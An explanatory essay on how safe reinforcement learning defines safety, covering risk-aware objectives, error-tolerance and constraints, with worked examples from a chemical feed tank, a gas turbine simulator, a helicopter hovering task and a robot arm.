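# Definitions of AI safety for learning agents: risk-awareness, error-tolerance and the prevention of undesirable behaviour

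## What safety can mean for an agent that learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs, network controllers and language models. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to keep these agents from doing harm, during training or after deployment. They broadly share that aim but define safety in different ways, and an agent can be safe under one definition but not another. They have called an agent safe because it takes account of risk, because its mistakes do no lasting harm, because it copes with conditions it never met in training, or because it never does certain things.

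### How an agent learns, and why the harm can come first

A robot that carries coffee from a kitchen to office desks can learn by trial and error. Its state at each moment consists of its position and speed, how full the cup is, and where people are standing. It picks an action, such as turning left or speeding up, then receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward is a number, say +10 for a cup on the right desk and −1 for every minute on the way. The rule by which the robot picks an action in each state is its policy, usually written π. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compares the process to a child learning to ride a bicycle. The child tries something, falls off and adjusts, without being given a model of balance and friction or the correct angle for the handlebars.

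What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total reward over an episode such as one delivery, usually with later rewards counted for less:

$$G = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \gamma^{n-1} r_n$$

Here N is the number of actions in the episode, $r_n$ is the reward that follows the nth of them, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. Only the first reward counts if γ is 0, but when γ is near 1, a one-minute detour is worth taking if it leads to a better delivery later.

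The robot starts with no information about which actions earn reward, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results are still unknown. A common method, called ε-greedy, is to take the action that looks best so far most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Training is the period when the policy is still changing, and deployment is the period when the robot does its job. The policy is often fixed during deployment, though some agents keep learning.

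An agent that learns by trial and error can cause harm early in training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) notes that most algorithms start with no outside knowledge of the task, explore at random, and improve only after they have gathered enough information. Until then, their random actions can damage the agent or injure somebody. The *Social Impact* section of the AI textbook at artint.info gives the example of a coffee robot. The best way to deliver coffee may be perfectly safe, but while learning it the robot might hit people or throw the coffee, and receive its negative reward only afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

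Any action a learning agent takes can cause harm, not only the deliberately random ones. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an agent unsure how its surroundings work is also unsure what any action will lead to, so every step is in some sense exploratory and might end in catastrophe. Even the action that looks best to an untrained robot is a guess. Yet according to *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), research has traditionally judged an agent by its final policy and overlooked how it behaved while learning.

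Attaching a large penalty to accidents may not prevent them. A robot learns nothing from the penalty until it has had the accident or something like it, and even a robot that knows the penalty may choose to risk an accident. Suppose a shortcut through a crowded lobby earns 10 extra points but carries a one-in-twenty chance of a collision, which has a reward of −100. The expected gain is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 points, so a robot that maximises expected return takes the shortcut. Bista gives this as a reason for separating what the designer wants from what must not happen. The second is usually called a constraint, a limit on harm that the agent must meet whatever the reward.

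### A field, a finished system and a way of learning

Definitions of AI safety are confusing partly because the term can refer to a field of research, the safety of a finished system, or the safety of the process by which a system learns. For example, a robot may now be safe to work beside even though its training wrecked three prototypes.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the simplest account of the field in *What Is AI Safety?*: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception and defend it against two narrower ideas. One restricts the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, the other to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They argue that a good concept of the field should explain why its central projects belong together and should help to reduce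 harm. They think restricting the field to catastrophe does badly on both counts, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and bears on both small and large harms. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both were in its training text. Restricting the field to safety engineering would exclude theoretical work, such as research on whether an intelligent agent would have its own reasons to seek power.

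Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that so broad a field need not neglect the worst dangers. They say work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm. This is right, but it relies on funders comparing measurable present harms with speculative future ones, which is difficult. Publication counts don't fit the view that AI safety is about preventing catastrophe. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 2,182 AI safety papers, found 28 on catastrophic risk, or 1.3%. It also found that 37% framed no harm, which doesn't fit the Safety Conception well either, at least as a description of what researchers write.

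*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as ensuring that systems function as intended throughout their lifecycle, while mitigating risks, preventing harm and "averting undesirable behavior". This definition matters for a learning agent because the lifecycle includes training and because undesirable behaviour is listed separately from harm. The paper doesn't define undesirable behaviour, but the term is best kept for conduct that the designer or user has forbidden, whatever reward it brings. For example, a coffee robot that reads the papers on people's desks may injure nobody and still be doing something its owner has forbidden. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) classes safe exploration as a problem of undesirable behaviour during training.

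"Function as intended" is the weak part of this definition. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers have confused safety with meeting a system's intent, whereas in safety engineering the intent itself may be a source of harm. A robot designed to run while delivering coffee could scald someone it bumps into and still be working as intended. The definition is also hard to apply to learning agents, which do hardly anything intended early in training. Read strictly, it would mean that no agent that learns from scratch could be safe.

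For a finished system, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a property: the system avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. That leaves open what to check. In February 2025 a workshop of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) put the question to researchers from control theory, machine learning and neighbouring fields, and its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), concedes that no single concise definition exists. It sorts the answers by what the system has to be safe with respect to:

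- **System states.** The system stays within limits that someone has written down: a car never exceeds the speed limit, a quadrotor (a small four-propeller aircraft) never hits the ceiling. Some participants preferred a record, such as miles driven without an accident, and others something as loose as "avoiding harm".
- **Adversaries.** The system withstands deliberate interference, which is one part of robustness.
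- **People.** Those who deal with the system can understand what it will do and where its limits are. A system may meet its technical limits and still seem unsafe to the people around it, and some participants counted a right answer for wrong reasons as unsafe.

The participants did agree that the harm in an action depends on its context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but a hazard in the home of someone who needs care. Most of these notions can apply to an agent in training, but the accident record applies poorly. A thousand deliveries without a spill are evidence about the policies the agent used to make them, and its policy may change as it learns.

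García and Fernández give the standard definition for the learning process. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable system performance "and/or" respect safety constraints, during learning "and/or" deployment. Each "and/or" allows three readings (the first thing, the second, or both), so the definition covers nine different requirements. An agent that crashes five hundred times in training and never again meets one of these requirements, but it fails a far stricter one that allows no crashes at all.

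Later papers do not always keep the "or" in this definition. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), on the control of bus routes, summarises it as covering both learning and deployment, which is stricter than requiring safety in either one. Bista avoids the problem by listing training-time safety and deployment safety as separate notions with separate methods. This is better practice, because a claim that an agent "learned safely" means little unless the reader knows which period it covers.

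Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected five definitions that researchers might have in mind:

1. The dictionary sense: being protected from danger, risk or injury, or unlikely to cause them.
2. Acceptable risk: people control the dangers they recognise until the remaining risk is one they accept.
3. No unsafe states: humans label the states of the environment as safe or unsafe, and the agent never reaches an unsafe one.
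4. Obedience to human desires: the agent acts, reasons and generalises in line with what people want.
5. Reversible errors: the agent can get from any state it visits to any other state it visits, so it can always go back on a mistake.

The definitions in the list differ in generality (the dictionary one applies equally to a ladder), but they show how differently people treat mistakes. If safety means never reaching an unsafe state, a single visit to one is a failure. If it means acceptable risk, a certain number of bad outcomes is allowed. If it means only that errors must be reversible, an agent can take a wrong turn but must not fall down the stairs. This last idea comes from Moldovan and Abbeel, who observed in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

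### Risk, ignorance and four ways to be safe

None of the five definitions deals directly with the learner's main handicap, which is that it doesn't know how likely each outcome is. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) builds its definition around this problem. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so lukewarm coffee is not a safety issue. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. When they are unknown or only partly known, there is uncertainty instead, which is epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. Safety means reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events.

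The second half of this definition sets it apart from most others. Some decision theorists hold that probabilities can capture all uncertainty, which would remove the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Varshney keeps the distinction because harm often happens in rare or unexpected conditions, where training data are sparse or absent and an average over past cases is a poor guide. A new agent lacks data about nearly every situation and has to explore to get them, so it reduces its uncertainty by taking risks of unknown size. During training, reducing uncertainty therefore conflicts with reducing risk, which need not happen when a program learns from a fixed set of records.

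Varshney also takes over four strategies from engineering:

- **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard instead of controlling it, as when the builder of an airship leaves out the hydrogen. In machine learning this might mean using only models that people can interpret, or dropping features that have no causal link to the outcome.
- **Safety reserves** leave a margin between the load a structure is designed for and the load that would break it. The counterpart is a model that does tolerably under the worst plausible assumptions and not only under the likeliest.
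- **Safe fail** means that the system remains safe when it fails at its task. Electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers and the dead man's switch on a train all work this way. A prediction program can do something similar by declining to answer and passing the case to a human.
- **Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the core system, such as audits, training for operators and posted warnings.

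Most of these have an obvious version for the coffee robot: a lid on the cup, a speed well below the one at which it tips over, a brake that engages when the software crashes, and a briefing for the staff. Safe fail is the hardest to transfer. Varshney's examples from machine learning are programs that make predictions, which can decline to answer while a person looks at the case. A robot halfway across a busy corridor has no such neutral option, because standing still is also an action and may be a bad one. Varshney sees a related difficulty even for prediction programs. They usually decline when their confidence is low, but the confidence score means very little in regions with no training data.

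### Risk-awareness and error-tolerance

The literature does not use "risk-aware" consistently. García and Fernández use it for methods that replace the plain expected return with another objective, including constrained objectives. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) lists risk-aware methods, safe exploration, constraints and robustness as separate families.

An example that García and Fernández borrow from Heger, an early researcher on the subject, shows how changing an agent's objective can change which policy it chooses. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst-case return of 44 + 2γ. For the other policy, both are 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximizes expected return picks the first, but one that ranks policies by their worst outcome picks the second, giving up one point on average to avoid a return that could be 266 points lower.

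From here on, risk-awareness means estimating the chance and severity of bad outcomes and choosing actions accordingly. The definition includes severity because safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sets out. Reinforcement learning researchers often measure something narrower, such as the probability of entering an error state (a state labelled in advance as harmful or forbidden) or the variance of the return, which counts unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones. A good estimate should also reflect how little the agent knows. If two routes each look one per cent risky, but the agent has taken one a thousand times and the other only ten, it has less reason to trust the second estimate. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that makes this distinction by approximating the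 variance of its risk estimates and using it to work out how confident it can be that the risk is below a certain level.

"Error-tolerance" is vaguer still. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) includes "error tolerance" in a list of topics that other authors have called research priorities, without defining it. The word has two quite different ordinary senses. It can mean that something keeps working after an error, as when a bridge stays up under an overloaded lorry, or that people accept a certain number of errors, as when a factory ships a batch with two faulty parts in a thousand.

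Error-tolerance is used here only in the first sense. An agent and its surroundings are error-tolerant if they are arranged so that someone or something can undo a mistake, absorb it or stop it before it does lasting harm. Reversible errors, safety reserves and safe fail are ways of achieving this. Error budget is a better term for the second sense, the number or rate of errors that a safety requirement permits. Many methods include an error budget. In the formulation that Gu and colleagues use, the agent maximises return while keeping its expected cost at or below a bound, and any bound above zero permits some harm. They warn that a bound of zero may make the agent perform badly at its task, which is a practical reason to permit some harm, though permitting it does not make it less severe.

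An agent can be risk-aware or error-tolerant without being both. A robot that explores an empty room at random while carrying a lidded cup of cold water has no risk-awareness, but its mistakes hardly matter. A robot that judges every corner carefully while carrying an open pot of boiling coffee is risk-aware, but its first misjudgement may scald someone badly enough to need hospital treatment.

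## Control of a chemical feed tank: safety as a low risk of entering an error state

Some chemical plants have a feed tank just before a distillation column, the tower that separates a mixture into its components. Liquid enters the tank at an uneven rate, and a controller sets the outflow rate. The column works best with a steady feed. But a steady outflow lets the tank level rise and fall with the inflow, and the level must not get too high or too low. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, used this task to test a definition of safety. They define an agent's risk as the probability that it ever enters an error state, and require this risk to stay below a limit the user chooses.

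An episode in the simulated tank lasts 16 steps. At each step the agent picks one of 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05. Its reward for choosing rate F is −(F − 0.8)², so the best return is zero, earned by choosing 0.8 every time. The liquid level starts at 0.4 and has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. At each step the level changes by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. The inflow is random, with an average that starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and ends at 1.2. If the level leaves its range, the agent has entered an error state and the episode ends.

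An agent that only maximised return would hold the outflow at 0.8. With average inflows, the level would climb to 0.74 by the fourth step, just under the limit. A rough calculation from the published spread of the inflows gives about a 30% chance that the level has exceeded the limit by then.

### Learning risk in the same way as reward

Geibel and Wysotzki write Φ for the set of error states. If $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ are the states that an agent passes through, the risk of following policy π from state x is

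$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P(\text{some } x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x)$$

The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless final state, such as a goal. In every other state, it depends on the actions that follow under the policy.

A new agent doesn't know this probability, but it can learn it in the same way that it learns to predict its return. Geibel and Wysotzki add a second signal, $\bar r$, which is 1 once if the episode reaches an error state and 0 at all other times. The total over an episode is therefore either 1 or 0, and its average is the risk:

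$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = E\left[\sum_{i} \bar r_i \,\middle|\, x_0 = x\right]$$

If 7 episodes in 100 end in an error, the totals average 0.07. The sum has no discount factor, so a late error counts as much as an early one.

They then adapt Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which the agent keeps an estimate for every action in every state. After taking action u in state x and arriving in state x′, the agent updates its estimate of the risk:

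$$\bar Q(x,u) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(x,u) + \alpha\left(\bar r + \bar Q(x',u^*)\right)$$

Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, and u* is the action that currently looks best in x′. Suppose α is 0.1, the old estimate was 0.02, and the agent has moved without error to a state with an estimated risk of 0.30. The new estimate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048. Over many episodes, high estimates spread backwards from the error states to the states and actions that lead to them.

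The agent now has an expected return V and a risk ρ for each state, and it combines them in one criterion:

$$V_{\xi} = \xi V - \rho$$

The agent starts with the weight ξ at zero, so that only risk matters, and learns a policy with roughly the lowest risk it can achieve. This shows whether any policy is likely to meet the user's limit on risk, ω. The agent then raises ξ in small steps, relearning after each one, until the risk exceeds ω. The aim is to give the return as much influence as the limit allows. An ω of 0.1 permits one episode in ten to end in an error state, and an ω of zero would permit none.

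This is closely related to penalising the agent for errors. If return and risk use the same discount factor, a weight of ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, so a weight of 0.1 amounts to a penalty of 10 points. The advantage is that the designer states the acceptable risk and the algorithm searches for the weight, so the designer doesn't have to guess a penalty without knowing how much risk the agent will end up taking. The search is a heuristic, though, and can miss the best policy that meets the risk limit.

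Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the algorithm on a grid of 36 squares, with 11 error states along two edges, one goal next to them and another in the far corner. The agent slipped in a wrong direction on 21% of its moves, and the risk limit was 0.13. The policy with the lowest risk kept all 25 non-error squares within the limit and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46 but put two squares over the limit. The algorithm found a policy between these two that kept every square within the limit.

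The tank experiment compared two agents with an earlier mathematical method by Li and colleagues, which works out all the outflows in advance. One agent could see the tank level at each step. The other, like Li and colleagues' method, had to commit to a fixed sequence. The table shows the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so smaller numbers are better. The figures for the agents are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each learned policy.

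| Controller | Risk limit 20% | Risk limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed sequence | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learning agent, fixed sequence | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learning agent that sees the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The agent that could see the tank level did best at both risk limits, but it had information that Li and colleagues' controller lacked. Comparing the two fixed sequences is fairer, and there the learning agent did better than the controller at 20% but worse at 10%. Its main advantage is that it needs only samples of the inflows, not a model of them. In a harder version of the task, the agent also had to keep the concentrations of two substances within limits. The lowest risk it achieved was 6.2%, so none of its policies would have been acceptable for a plant that required 5%. Geibel and Wysotzki expected more measurements to lower the risk.

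All of these numbers are for finished policies. The algorithm does not limit errors during training, and the agent learns which levels are dangerous by reaching them. Testing also produces errors, since a policy with a risk of 10% will make about 100 in 1,000 episodes. These errors are harmless in a simulation but would be unacceptable in most real plants.

### Variance, worst case and conditional value at risk

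Most earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning concerned how much the return varies or how low it can fall. Suppose a coffee robot has a slow route that always returns 12 and a fast route that, in 100 deliveries, returns 20 in 90 of them, 15 in nine and 5 in one, for an average of 19.4.

One criterion subtracts the variance of the return R, multiplied by a constant k, from its average:

$$E(R) - k\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

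The fast route has a variance of about 4.1, so it scores 15.3 when k is 1, which is better than the slow route, but 11.1 when k is 2, which is worse.

In symbols, the worst-case criterion from Heger's example is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ R(w)$$

where w ranges over all the sequences of events that are possible under policy π.
The worst return is 5 on the fast route and 12 on the slow one, so the robot goes slowly.

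García and Fernández describe a version of Q-learning for this criterion, in which the agent lowers its estimate for an action whenever the result is worse than expected and never raises it. They report that Gaskett tested it in a world with a cliff and random movements and found "extreme pessimism". The algorithm could make a robot permanently avoid a good corridor after one unlucky trip.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is less drastic. It is the average over the worst outcomes, where α is now the fraction of outcomes to include:

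$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(R) = E\left[R \mid R \le F_R^{-1}(\alpha)\right]$$

The term $F_R^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the return that marks off the worst fraction α of returns. The worst tenth of the fast deliveries consists of nine returns of 15 and one of 5, which average 14, so the robot takes the fast route.

Some of these criteria are also hard to compute. Gu and colleagues note that optimising the mean minus the variance, or a percentile of the return, is in general NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large problems of this kind quickly. The probability of an error is easier to estimate because it is an ordinary expected sum.

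### Doing the task badly and doing harm

None of these calculations shows whether the delivery that returned 5 hurt anybody. The robot may have been late because it waited for a crowd to pass, and it may have knocked a visitor over on one of the deliveries that returned 20. If the reward depends only on the cup and the delivery time, the return can't show whether a delivery was safe.

Geibel and Wysotzki's main objection to measuring risk on the return is that, in a chemical plant, the return corresponds to the yield, and it seems inappropriate to make it also reflect the cost of an explosion when human lives are affected. They also point out that a dangerous policy can be very predictable. In their grid, heading for the error states as fast as possible produced no more variance than heading for the goals as fast as possible.

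They tested the objection on the tank, using an algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch with a setting that runs from risk-seeking to worst-case behaviour. Whatever the setting, the agent learned to hold the outflow at 0.8. This policy has a return of zero in every episode, so its return and CVaR are the best possible and its variance is zero. Yet by the rough calculation above, the level leaves its range in about three episodes out of ten.

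The test was somewhat biased against return-based measures. Geibel and Wysotzki gave error states a value of zero, as if the controller went on to run perfectly after each violation, so the return contained no information about errors. With a large enough penalty for errors, holding the outflow at 0.8 would have had a variable return and a bad worst case, and the setting would probably have mattered. But the designer would then have to choose a penalty again, with the difficulties described earlier.

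A better reply is to keep the measure and apply it to something else. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent a safety cost C, separate from the reward, and limits its CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = E\left[C \mid C \ge F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right] \le d$$

For costs, CVaR averages the highest values, since those are the worst. Yang shows why limiting the average cost may not be enough, using an agent that can move or stay still at each of two steps. Each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the average cost must not exceed 1.8. The best policy is to move with probability 0.9 at each step. Its average cost is exactly 1.8, but in 81% of episodes the agent moves twice and the cost is 2. A CVaR limit of 1.8 on the worst half of episodes would rule this policy out, because all of those episodes cost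 2.

Used this way, CVaR no longer counts a poor delivery as a harmful one. It can also reflect the severity of errors, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's measure would count a level slightly above 0.75 and a burst tank as one error each. But CVaR adds little if all errors are equally bad and each one ends the episode. For example, if 2% of episodes end in an error with a cost of 1, the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 0.2, and halving the probability of an error halves the CVaR.

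*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) uses a similar remedy. The agent learns a whole distribution of outcomes instead of an average, and the method adds a separate risk term based on the safety costs the agent has experienced. The full distribution doesn't help much if the original cost function leaves out the danger.

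The objection is therefore valid for risk measures applied to a reward that omits the harm, but not for variance, worst case or CVaR in general. For a program that invests somebody's savings, for example, a very low return is itself the harm, and any line between error states and other losses would be rather arbitrary.

### Caution before the agent knows its risk

All of these measures depend on probabilities that a new agent hasn't yet estimated. If it starts by assuming that every action has zero risk, its estimates will satisfy any risk limit even when its actions are dangerous. Yang concludes that, in general, nobody can ensure safety during training if the agent learns from scratch. A risk-aware agent can at least act more cautiously when its risk estimates are uncertain.

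Mitta and colleagues, in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that does this. It can see which nearby states are unsafe, but it doesn't know how reliably its actions work. For each action in each state it keeps a count of where the action has led, starting from a prior, a set of invented counts that represent its initial belief. From these counts it calculates an expected risk $\bar\varrho$, the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps if it then acts as safely as it can. It combines this with $\bar V$, the approximate variance of its belief about that risk, in a cautious upper estimate:

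$$B = \bar\varrho + \sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}}$$

C is the confidence the agent requires. The agent may take an action only if B is below the risk limit. If no action qualifies, it takes one with the lowest expected risk. C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so the agent can gradually try actions it was unsure of.

Suppose an action has an expected risk of 2%, a variance of 0.0004 and a limit of 5%. When C is 0.9, B is 8% and the agent refuses the action, but when C is 0.5, B is 4% and the agent may take it. A weakness of this method is that C depends on visits to the state rather than trials of the action, so an agent that has tried only other actions there will become less cautious about this one without learning anything new about it.

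Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent had to cross a narrow bridge and slipped on 4% of its moves. The agent looked two steps ahead. The table gives averages over ten agents that could move in four directions or stay still. A failure means entering an unsafe state during training, and the remaining episodes ran out of time.

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
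|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Rough | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

With an uninformative prior, the agent failed in 28% of episodes under the stricter limit, against 11% under the looser one, because it got stuck repeating the same action. When it first saw an unsafe square nearby, it rated every action as too risky and had no basis for choosing the safest, so it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then had the lowest estimated risk, and the agent chose it on every later visit. In one run it kept standing still on the same square until it slipped off.

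The rough prior did better than the accurate one at the same limit because it overestimated the chance of slipping, at 25% instead of 4%, so the agent kept further away from the edge. Such an overestimate won't always help. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agent with the rough prior and the 1% limit crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and failed 14.5 times.

The limits in this experiment are also looser than they look, because they apply only to the next two steps, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's limit covers a whole episode. The shortest crossing takes 22 steps, so an agent that ran a 1% risk of failure every two steps would fail on about one crossing in ten.

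Later researchers have also found that an agent can be too cautious to learn. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent trains with a shield, a filter that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high, and learns the model used to estimate that risk during training. A cautious shield could keep the agent on the first fairly safe route it found, even if an unexplored route might be safer. A more optimistic shield allowed unfamiliar actions until experience showed that they were unsafe. This helped the agent explore, but it could discover that some actions were unsafe by having accidents.

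*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles an agent's uncertainty about how the world works by sampling several possible models and requiring the agent to meet its constraints in all of them. This is worst-case reasoning about what the agent doesn't know, not about how random events turn out. Under certain mathematical conditions, the method keeps the agent safe throughout learning with high probability.

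Researchers still use Geibel and Wysotzki's measure, and now apply it to training as well. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) tracks the probability of entering an unsafe state both while the agent learns and under the final policy. For the final policy, that probability was zero on both a grid task and a car-driving task.

The best evidence that an agent should act on its uncertainty comes from *SEVI*, in which Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a real robot arm to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching forbidden parts of a circuit board. Before each action, a neural network estimated the risk of a future violation and its uncertainty, meaning how little evidence it had for that estimate. If either number was too high, a recovery policy took over and moved the arm somewhere safer. Over three three-hour training sessions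 per method, the arm averaged 56 unsafe events per session with no filter, 32 with a filter that used only the estimated risk, and 15 with one that also used the uncertainty. The two filters used the same recovery policy and the same kind of network, so the difference between them is good evidence for taking uncertainty into account. The benefit was much smaller on a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, where unsafe events fell from 360 to 310.

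Before the arm began training, however, people had recorded 50 successful attempts and 200 recoveries from near-failures, and the network had learned from examples of failure. Even then, the network detected only 57% of unsafe attempts when Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables.

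## A gas turbine and a helicopter: safety as never entering a forbidden state

A gas turbine running at high output can develop a humming in its combustion chamber, and strong humming damages the machine. If an agent learns to get the most power from a real turbine, one bad experiment might mean replacing the turbine, so a 10% risk of an error, as in the chemical tank, would be far too high. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), then working at Siemens, require that the agent never take a damaging step, even while it is learning.

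### Turbine states that look safe

Nobody has to label the turbine's states one by one. The designer sets a threshold τ on the reward, and any step that earns less than τ is fatal. Three kinds of state follow from this:

- In a supercritical state, no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal step later.
- In a critical state, the agent can still escape, but at least one action is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state.
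- In a safe state, no action has either problem.

The simulated turbine, BurnSim, has a fuel level f between 0 and 1 and a humming level h. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, raises it by 0.05 or leaves it alone. The humming then changes as follows:

$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2 f_{t+1} h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right)$$

Strong humming therefore grows when the fuel is above 0.5 and dies down when it is below. The reward rises with output and falls with humming, and τ is −1:

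$$r_t = 4 f_{t+1}^2 - \left(\frac{h_{t+1} - f_{t+1}/5}{5}\right)^2$$

A step that ends with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 0.8 earns about 3.2, which looks good. But these equations imply that the agent is already in a supercritical state. Even if it cuts the fuel at every step, the humming reaches 7.8 by the seventh step and the reward falls to −1.2. If the humming had been 0.7, cutting the fuel at every step would have worked, and the reward would have fallen no lower than about −0.8.

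The agent stays out of supercritical states with the help of a backup policy, which leads it back to safe, familiar states. Many plants already have a cautious controller that can do this. Otherwise the agent can learn a backup policy by maximising the lowest reward still to come, instead of the sum of rewards:

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[R^a_{s,s'},\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\right]$$

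Here $R^a_{s,s'}$ is the reward for going from state s to s′ with action a. An action's value is therefore the worst single reward the agent could receive from that action onwards, if it acts as well as it can afterwards.

Before trying an action, the agent consults a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took the action and then followed the backup policy. Hans and colleagues think engineers can rarely write such a function in advance, so the agent learns it from the data it has collected. The agent also explores in levels, trying all the apparently safe actions in states near the start before moving on to states further away. If it reaches a state where it can't judge its actions, the backup policy takes over.

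Hans and colleagues ran two experiments. The first used a handwritten backup policy that raised the fuel if it was at 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise. In the second, the agent learned its backup policy from a teacher's record of 324 steps. Neither agent took a fatal step. The learned backup policy was worse, so the safety function rejected some actions unnecessarily early and the second agent explored a smaller area. Even so, a standard learning algorithm trained on either agent's data found a policy as good as the optimal one, with an average reward of 1.166.

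BurnSim is an easy test, since it has only two state variables and no randomness. Hans and colleagues count an action as fatal if it has any chance of leading directly to a fatal step. If random disturbances could be arbitrarily large, every action might therefore be fatal and no state would be safe. They also left open how to estimate the errors in a learned safety function.

The threshold also mixes harm with reward, which Geibel and Wysotzki had objected to in the case of chemical plants. In BurnSim, the threshold allows humming up to about 7.2 when the fuel is at 0.5 but 10.5 when it is at 0.9, because the extra output makes up for the extra humming.

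### A helicopter that starts from a safe controller

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) presents a method that divides states into known and unknown ones and needs no list of forbidden states. In the paper's hardest flying task, a simulated helicopter has to hover near a fixed point in the wind for 6,000 steps. Twelve numbers describe its state and four describe each action. The helicopter crashes if it drifts more than 20 metres away, exceeds 5 metres per second along any axis, tilts more than 30 degrees from its target orientation or spins too fast.

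The agent keeps a memory of cases, each consisting of a state, an action and an estimate of the return from there. A state s is known if its distance d from the nearest stored state is no more than a threshold θ:

$$\min_i d(s, s_i) \le \theta$$

García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states under a baseline behaviour, an existing controller that flies safely but not very well. They assume that every error state is an unknown state, although many unknown states are harmless.

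The agent first learns to imitate the baseline. When it stored everything the baseline did, the agent still kept crashing after 100 episodes and 600,000 cases, because small differences in its actions added up and led it into unfamiliar states. García and Fernández got better results by letting the baseline act only in unknown states and storing a new case each time it did. The resulting policy needed fewer than 50,000 cases and did not crash, though it hovered slightly less well than the baseline.

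The agent then tries to improve this policy. In a known state, it takes the stored action plus a random change drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the helicopter is back in a known one. The agent learns only from episodes with a return close to the best so far, and replaces a stored action only if the new one turned out better than expected. A larger σ lets it discover more but takes it further into unknown states.

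With σ at 0.0009 or below, the helicopter never crashed in 5,000 episodes of learning, averaged over ten runs. At 0.0009, its return was about −36,000 per episode, up from −85,000 for the initial policy. With σ at 0.009, the return improved to about −15,000, but with what García and Fernández call "a low number" of crashes. An evolutionary method that had won a helicopter competition had a slightly better return, −14,000, but far more crashes.

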